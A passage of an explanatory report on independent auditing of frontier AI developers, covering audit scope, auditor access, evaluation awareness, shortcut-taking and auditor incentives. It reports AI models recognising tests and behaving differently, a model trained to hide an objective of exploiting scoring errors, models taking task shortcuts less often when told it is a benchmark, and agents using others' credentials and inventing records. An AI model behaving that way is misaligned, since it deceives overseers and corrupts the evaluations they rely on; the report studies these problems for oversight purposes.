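An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a model could be obsolete before the auditor's report on it appears. The auditor's findings about the company would stay relevant longer, which is probably the best practical argument for examining the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues would check the things that change fastest most often. Auditors would review governance and security once or twice a year, and again after a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the live service continuously and raise an alarm if it moved outside the audited settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on, and the auditor would automatically downgrade it if a condition failed. Holders of aviation approvals already have to seek an amendment when their business changes too much to meet the original terms.

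At the time of the proposal, nearly all outside assessments of AI models were one-off. To audit a model as it changes, auditors need a rule for which changes matter. Accountants can call an error material if it exceeds some share of profits, but AI auditors have no agreed threshold for deciding whether a slight improvement in a model's chemistry ability matters. Auditors also need ways to detect changes. Researchers can sometimes detect a change in a model's weights by sending it test prompts and comparing the answers with a record of earlier ones, called a "fingerprint". They have done little work on detecting a new system prompt or filter from outside, though developers can change those far more easily than they can train a new model.

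Outside evaluators working inside the company could fill part of this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they work continuously at each developer and publish a detailed report at least quarterly, roughly one for each generation of model. They would first examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended.

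### Narrower reviews

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, proposes a narrower role for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. The Forum's report excludes broader auditing and checks on legal compliance, and it advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum considers that a few targeted checks may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

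Such modesty is reasonable because few people can do the work and every outsider with access to a secret might leak it. In the biological weapon example, assessors of this kind could do the first three checks in the table well, but they would probably not find the other versions of the model or learn whether anyone had objected to the release. The report concedes that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, not how they perform under stress. Modesty also suits the group's members, who would have less to disclose.

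*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a voluntary checklist for outside evaluators that has a similar limit. The checklist sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation but does not require access to source code, the development process or staff.

A compliance review is narrow in a different way, because it checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) uses the term for an outside check of this kind, and reports that Anthropic and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews. The work can still go deep, since the reviewer may need interviews and internal records. Its main advantage is that a written standard already exists, so the reviewer and the company can argue about facts instead of what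 safety requires.

The paper distinguishes these reviews from adequacy reviews, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework would control the risk if the company followed it. The difference matters because each company writes its own framework. A developer could promise extra safeguards only for a model that can design a new virus without human help. If its current model cannot, the developer adds none, and a reviewer can truthfully report full compliance even though the model might still be able to guide a student through making a known virus.

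A compliance review is still worth having. It would reveal a broken promise, and a company that expects a review has a reason to keep its promises or at least make them precise. But readers could easily mistake a clean result for a finding that the model is safe.

### The danger of box-ticking

A long list of things to examine can lead auditors to work through it mechanically. Brundage and colleagues raise this objection themselves and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people start to optimise a measure once it becomes a target. If auditors count signed checklists and staff interviews, a developer can simply produce more of them. Inspectors who review American financial audits have repeatedly complained that the audits are too procedural and risk missing systemic problems. Written standards can also take years to revise, while AI models change within months.

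They reply that the goals should be fixed and the methods left open. Auditors would choose their own tests and widen the inquiry when something looked odd. They would also spend part of their time attacking the system, just as companies already hire experts to break into their networks. An oversight body would repeat some audits and check whether two auditors with the same evidence reached the same conclusion. If they usually disagreed, it would know that the standards were too vague.

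This only partly meets the objection. The proposal concedes that loose standards let a company shop for a lenient auditor, and that there are no agreed detailed criteria for a frontier AI audit yet, so an oversight body would have little to enforce at first. But a narrower scope would not help much, because a company can game a short list at least as easily as a long one. The bigger problem with a wide scope is the time it takes. A small team with three weeks would learn more by examining two risks thoroughly than by looking briefly at everything. The proposal allows this, provided that the report states what the auditors left out and why, and that other audits cover the rest.

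Even the broadest proposal assumes that the people who sign the forms understand what they are signing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no earlier scheme in which auditors checked whether a developer's staff understood their own systems. As AI models write more of the code, a manager could honestly complete every line of a release checklist without understanding how the new model works.

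## How much access auditors need and when their results can be trusted

To check the claim about biological weapons, the auditor needed a version of the model without safeguards, logs from the live service and a list of every other version. A developer might agree to all of that, or it might offer her only an ordinary customer account, in which case her report would deserve much less trust. Even with wider access, an accurate test result can be a poor guide to the product that customers use.

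### Levels of access

A language model answers a prompt with a long series of calculations in layers. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next word, and the user sees only the selected word. An outsider can have access to only that word or to much more of the model's workings. Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale of access from earlier research.

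| Level | What an auditor can see or do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts, read answers and refusals, and see basic documents | Basic assurance and some of the model's weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities, some activations and test results, and fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) | A better estimate of what the model can do when someone pushes it |
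| White-box | Also see the weights, all activations, the training data and the design documents | Probably the most accurate view of the risks |

The scale leaves out which versions of the model the auditor can reach. Black-box tests on a helpful-only version would teach her more about dangerous abilities than the same tests on the public product. It also leaves out conversations with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

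### Why developers refuse

Developers worry that giving auditors access could expose trade secrets and private data and make the model easier to steal. Design documents describe methods that a rival would like to copy, and an auditor may later work for that rival. Training data and customer logs contain personal information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it. Each auditor's login is also another account that someone trying to steal the weights could break into. Hurel and colleagues also list accidental leaks, logins left active after the audit, and tampering by someone with permission to change the model.

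Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders, through an API alone, worked out features of a model, extracted some of its training data or trained an imitation on its answers. But a developer that sells API access to the public has already accepted those risks, so they are a weak reason to refuse an auditor the same access. The developer has a much stronger case for refusing when the auditor wants a copy of the weights.

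Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some leading companies allow almost no outside access to their unreleased models while others are fairly open. These companies have similar secrets to protect, so security probably doesn't explain all the refusals.

### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its answers. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and their own expectations influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why a model behaved as it did. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in Welsh. The fault might lie in a filter that reads only English or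 in the model's training, and each needs a different fix. Someone who sees only the answers can't easily tell which it is. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see the model's internals and the records of how the developer built it.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum an auditor should accept, because it lets auditors test the actual system rather than a description of it, works on any kind of model, and exposes fewer secrets. They left open when an auditor needs more access. They also claimed that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this assumes that the model responds to testers and customers in the same way.

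The best direct comparison of access levels is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting mistakes made by the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

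This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from a single failure, and a different team might have done better with the API. The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. Players in such a game also have good reason to suspect a fault in the model, whereas a real auditor may be looking for one that isn't there.

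### Trading access for data and computing power

Most of this debate treats access as the only thing an auditor can run short of. In November 2026 Sarah Cen returned to the question with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho. They simulated audits whose answers they already knew to test how far more data or computing power could make up for less access.

The auditor in these simulations is a "probe", a small neural network that takes in evidence about a model and outputs a verdict. The researchers varied how far into the model the probe had access (ℓ), how many queries or transcripts it received (*n*), and how many adjustable numbers it contained (*p*), a measure of computing power. They trained probes for every combination and recorded the best score for each as P(ℓ, *n*, *p*).

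All the combinations of access and data with the same score, such as P = 0.9, form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. Where the curve slopes, an auditor with less access can get the same score by using more data, and the slope shows how much more is needed. Where the curve runs parallel to the data axis, extra data makes no difference.

One task was to measure how differently a simple yes-or-no program treats two groups of people:

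gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

A program that approves half of one group and 30 per cent of the other has an approval gap of 0.2. The researchers trained 1,650 approval programs, and the probe had to estimate each one's gap from between 4 and 100 answers. With all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. It makes sense that deeper access helped least, because the gap depends only on the program's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. Someone checking a hiring tool for bias should probably ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

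Another task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

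A probe given only the program's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. On average, the raw score behind each answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More data helped little after about 100 queries.

The researchers also tested lie detection on four open-weight language models, the largest with 72 billion weights. The model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

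| Evidence available to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no view of the model's internals | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |
| Most data and deepest access, on the kind of lie used in training | 0.99 |
| Most data and deepest access, on unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give an auditor that one layer and keep the rest private, at least for this purpose. But how well transcripts could substitute for access varied between models. Probes that used only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, and Mistral's was the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

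The drop to 0.67 matters most for real audits, because an auditor searching for deception that nobody planted cannot train on examples of it in advance. The probe had learned to spot models that lie on instruction, and much of what it learned did not carry over to other lies. When models under pressure changed the answer they normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts usually made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probe learned more details of the lies it trained on.

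Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. A detector that scores about 0.96 might catch 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then a million replies contain 1,000 lies. The detector catches 900 of them and also flags 99,900 honest replies, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies is a lie.

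These audits were much simpler than real ones. The programs in the fairness and manipulation tasks took only five inputs each, and the probes could not follow up a suspicious answer, read documents or interview anyone. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which inflates the scores, although a better method might score higher with the same evidence. Drawing the level curves for a closed model requires the full range of access, which is what the developer and the auditor are arguing about. Either the developer has to draw them or researchers have to assume that an open model is similar enough.

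### A protein test that milk could pass

In 2008, Chinese investigators found that suppliers had been watering down milk and adding melamine, a chemical used in plastics. About 300,000 babies who drank formula made from this milk fell ill, many with kidney stones, and at least six died.

The milk had passed its protein test because the usual test measures nitrogen and multiplies the result by about 6.4 to estimate protein, since milk protein is roughly 16 per cent nitrogen. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so the test counts each gram of it as more than four grams of protein. The laboratories had measured the nitrogen correctly, but their method was sound only as long as nobody added nitrogen from another source. Buyers who paid by protein content had given suppliers a reason to add it.

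An AI test score is also a proxy for how the product will behave in use, which is harder to measure. Even an honest laboratory can report a correct score that predicts this behavior poorly.

### Is the audited model the one customers get?

The model a developer gives an auditor could differ from the one it sells. This could be fraud, but an engineer may also have loaded an old checkpoint for the audit by mistake, or the service may have changed since then.

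The auditor can compare a fingerprint of the audited copy with one of the public service, which she reaches through an ordinary customer account. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so she compares how often each answer appears over many attempts rather than looking for identical answers. The comparison catches large differences more reliably than small ones, and it may miss a version that only some customers receive. The developer must not know which account is hers. In the simulation with the dishonest developer, an auditor who saw only the answers the developer chose to report could do no better than guess.

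Comparing files is more exact. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different code. If the weights on the company's servers have the same hash as the weights the auditor tested, the two sets of weights are almost certainly identical. The auditor still has to confirm that the service runs those weights, with the same system prompt and filters.

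### Models that recognise tests

Even if auditors test the right model, it may behave differently than it does in normal use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it in the written reasoning that some models produce before an answer, and from acting on it. Measured rates of evaluation awareness vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

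To measure how well models recognize tests, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

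Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The exact ranking is also somewhat uncertain, because the choice of questions could change a model's score by as much as 0.08, and the gap between the best and worst models was only 0.13.

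Counting how often models mention being tested gives much less consistent results. On 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing six models' reasoning in a safety test with their reasoning in similar cases from the company's coding product. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each of six open-weight models' answers on an honesty test. The studies used different models and tests, so they do not contradict each other.

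Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it can recognise one without saying so. Li and colleagues note that models without written reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but that their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of them. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card (safety report) for Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of testing is significant and "not always verbalized".

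To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic examined its models' internals during automated audits. A second program then judged whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate a reader can't correct the audit's other results for the effect of awareness.

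Models can behave worse when they spot a test. In the OpenAI study, they respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen think this depended on what the models took the test to be about. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they identified the right purpose in their reasoning, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

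The study shows that an auditor may not know whether evaluation awareness has raised or lowered a model's score, so she can't correct for it by marking down every good result. She can instead run the same test with and without signs that it is a test, and publish both results.

A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. OpenAI found that as training for general ability went on, its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen, in games as well as safety tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of testing has already influenced the results of tests of whether they behave as their developers intend.

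### Scores that depend on how testers count cheating

A model may also reach the right result by a shortcut that the tester did not intend. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's models did this on one task that invites it. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

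Shortcuts at this rate can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 without shortcuts, takes a shortcut on 34 and fails the other 26. It scores 74 per cent if the tester counts shortcuts as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 61 per cent (40 out of 66) if the tester drops those runs.

The best figure depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a model to write its software should probably use the 40 per cent figure, because it wants the work done properly. That figure could badly mislead someone worried about hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for a way around their assigned task, and a tester who recorded only a failure would have missed the most important evidence of what they could do. The report should therefore give the number of shortcuts separately.

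Shortcuts are hard to find, partly because a human reader may not recognise one. peralice skimmed some runs that a grading program had marked as cheating and thought the program was wrong, but found on a closer look that the program was right. Auditors can include a few tasks that have no honest solution, so that any success on them must come from cheating or a fault in the test. A low cheating rate on those tasks is reassuring only if the model can't detect that they are a test.

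### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

One way to give auditors deep access is to have them work at the developer's offices. METR and Redwood did this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Hurel and colleagues apply ordinary security principles, such as giving each tester only the access the task requires, ending that access on a fixed date, and planning as if an intruder were already inside.

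For material too sensitive even for those few, Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system read it and give the auditors a summary. This could help, but the AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation contained several mistakes, and that investigation relied on one of the models it was examining. An auditor would want at least to choose the system that writes the summary and to check a sample of the original material.

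On-site work also creates a problem for the auditor, who needs to keep her test questions secret. If she runs them on the developer's computers, the developer could record them and train its next model on them. That model might then score well without being any safer.

Protected computing environments could guard both sides' secrets. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read, and can issue a signed statement of which software they loaded. The developer would load the model, the auditor would load her questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The signed statement could include the hash of the weights, and if the public service ran on similar chips, the auditor could check that customers were getting the model she had tested. The small trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also aimed to protect both sides'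 secrets.

Such an environment requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found flaws in sealed chips before. It also works best when the auditor knows her questions in advance. The investigators at OpenAI learned a lot by noticing that their data was incomplete and asking for more, which would be harder in an environment that releases only agreed results. Users of such an environment would need a quick way to agree on new questions.

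### Tests the model does not expect

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Chiodo wants similar checks for AI and says auditors must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking".

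An auditor can hide a test from the company by opening accounts under ordinary names, but hiding it from the model is harder, because the model may notice that her questions look like a test. Infobae reports that OpenAI's models can spot simulations built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Newer models may also recognise simulations that earlier models did not.

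The auditor may also need to hide her identity from the model. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to be an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer ones no longer do, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

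Instead of staging tests, auditors could read a random sample of real conversations with identifying details removed. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Nobody should wait for a customer to ask for a nerve agent to learn how the model responds. Random samples are also likely to miss rare failures, just as random checks of food packets are likely to miss rare defects.

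Evidence from real use can still improve staged tests. OpenAI argues that a test should match the range and length of the tasks a model does in practice. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, the company paused the model's internal use, built new tests from those incidents, and found that improving on the tests led to safer behaviour in use.

OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models. These agents found models using other people's credentials and inventing records without telling the user. But as OpenAI acknowledges, the findings depend on the agents' access and resources, and they don't show how often customers encounter this behaviour. An auditor could estimate that by looking for the same behaviour in a sample of real conversations.

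## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with all the access she needs can still write a lenient report if the company she examines chose her, pays her and can replace her next year. Other industries have relied on auditors in this position for decades, and their record includes some deadly failures and one very good experiment.

### Food plants that passed

Supermarkets and food manufacturers often require a supplier to pass a private audit, which the supplier usually arranges and pays for. The Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanut paste to Kellogg, was audited this way. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a food-industry training and inspection body, rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". People began falling ill with *Salmonella* that autumn. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 714 cases in 46 states and said the infection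 might have contributed to nine deaths.

Nestlé sent its own staff to look at Peanut Corporation of America's Georgia plant in 2002 and its Texas plant in 2006, and both times decided not to buy from the company, according to documents a House of Representatives committee released in 2009. These visits are only a loose comparison with audits the company paid for, because they took place years apart. The company also hid positive *Salmonella* tests from its customers, so an auditor with no conflict of interest might have missed the danger too.

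On 25 July 2011 another auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and the same "superior" rating. The auditor worked for a subcontractor of Primus Labs, the firm the farm had hired. About a week later, people who had eaten the farm's cantaloupes began to fall ill with *Listeria*. The CDC counted 147 cases and 33 deaths, and FDA investigators found the bacteria in 13 of 39 samples from the farm's packing facility.

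The auditor noted on the first page of the report that the farm put no disinfectant in its wash water. The farm still scored 96 points because, as House investigators found, the audit compared it with common industry practice rather than the FDA's recommendations. The problem was therefore the audit standard as well as how the auditor was paid.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of that work on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages its engineers who do this. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

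The new aircraft had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor reading. Boeing made this software much more powerful during testing, and some of the FAA staff responsible for certification did not know. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee's 2020 report on the crashes describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding engineers who acted for the FAA said they had perceived "undue pressure".

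In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. They class aviation as one in which public bodies take a large part in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of that work, so the formal description of a system can be misleading. The FAA understandably delegates because the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand the product, and the same reason applies to AI.

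### The Gujarat experiment

A few disasters can't show how often private audits mislead, because thousands of plants pass them every year without poisoning anyone. Measuring that requires repeating the audits and comparing the results. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published their findings in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

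Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could order a plant to close if its readings were too high. The four economists worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. They left 240 of them under the old system and moved the other 233, which they chose at random, to a new one with these changes:

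1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which did not depend on what they reported.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated about one reading in five.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, which are fine particles such as soot, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, whereas few of the engineers' were. This suggests that many of the auditors' readings were not real measurements.

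Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives and not from better auditors replacing worse ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, that cut would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions.

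The repeat checks probably deterred auditors more than the one-in-five rate suggests. If engineers recheck each invented reading with an independent probability of 0.2, and every recheck exposes an invention, an auditor's chance of being caught is 20 per cent for one invented reading and 89 per cent for ten.

The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced all its changes together, so it can't show whether pooled payment would have worked without random assignment, or how much the checks contributed. A later paper by the same economists, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), reports that when the regulator also doubled its own inspections at some plants, those plants complied only slightly more often. The economists attribute this to poor targeting, because the regulator had to choose the extra visits at random even though its staff already knew which plants to worry about.

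### Who the AI evaluators are, and who funds them

AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators and set the terms by contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's bills about AI auditors, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is secondhand, but the same incentive corrupted the reports in Gujarat.

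Evaluators have very different sources of income. LMArena (2026), which compares models by asking users which answer they prefer, sells evaluation services to AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. In January 2026 it announced $150 million in new investment at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and said its sales had reached an annual rate of $30 million. It measures how useful a model is, which developers want to know, so they have some reason to want accurate results. They would have less reason to want accuracy from a test that might delay a release.

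Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the charity METR in 2022 (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). According to METR, it is funded by donations from foundations and individuals and has never accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters. Donors have reportedly committed about $71 million recently, compared with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

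Even so, METR depends on the companies in other ways. They give it large amounts of free computing, as in the Hugging Face investigation, and it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant in that position would have to decline the job. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but the comparison seems fair.

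Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Epoch AI is a research group that publishes tests of AI models. Its *Support us* page lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from one funder, Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have said earlier that OpenAI had paid for its mathematics test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Donors also decide which risks get attention. METR concentrates on loss of control, but a fraud victim might have chosen a different risk.

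Business Standard reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. However, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from applicants.

### What the September pledges produced

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared the idea to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to it at once. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow. The comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' independence, since a bank can't choose its supervisors or end their access.

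Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The six-person team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and can publish without prior approval (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

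METR alone has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without permission, while those at the lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" checked a claim should therefore ask which level they had, because a company could block an unfavorable report from evaluators at the lowest level.

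OpenAI signed its agreements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Their tasks are narrower than those in Anthropic's arrangement with METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

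The published terms for Apollo can stand for the OpenAI side of a comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | An approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
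| Publishing | No prior approval | Two reports |
| What the company can remove | Listed categories only | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of material went, and whether that was justified | How the removals affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no log of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits the findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls the four groups good choices but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

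Other critics agree, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The evidence so far supports the critics' view of the pledge, since no employee works under those restrictions.

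Even the broader access at Anthropic has not always given the public much to check. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study began before the October announcement, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. An unofficial German version of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's statement that the company removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far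 more than is ideal.

Working inside a company may also make evaluators less independent. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that people who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise their new friends, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would help, but a new team would need weeks to learn how the company works.

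OpenAI says that Goodfire's work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers and will help them debug training runs. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord of 29 September calls for outside auditors or evaluators without saying who qualifies or what independence requires. Her company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is easy to check.

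### Three dismissals at OpenAI

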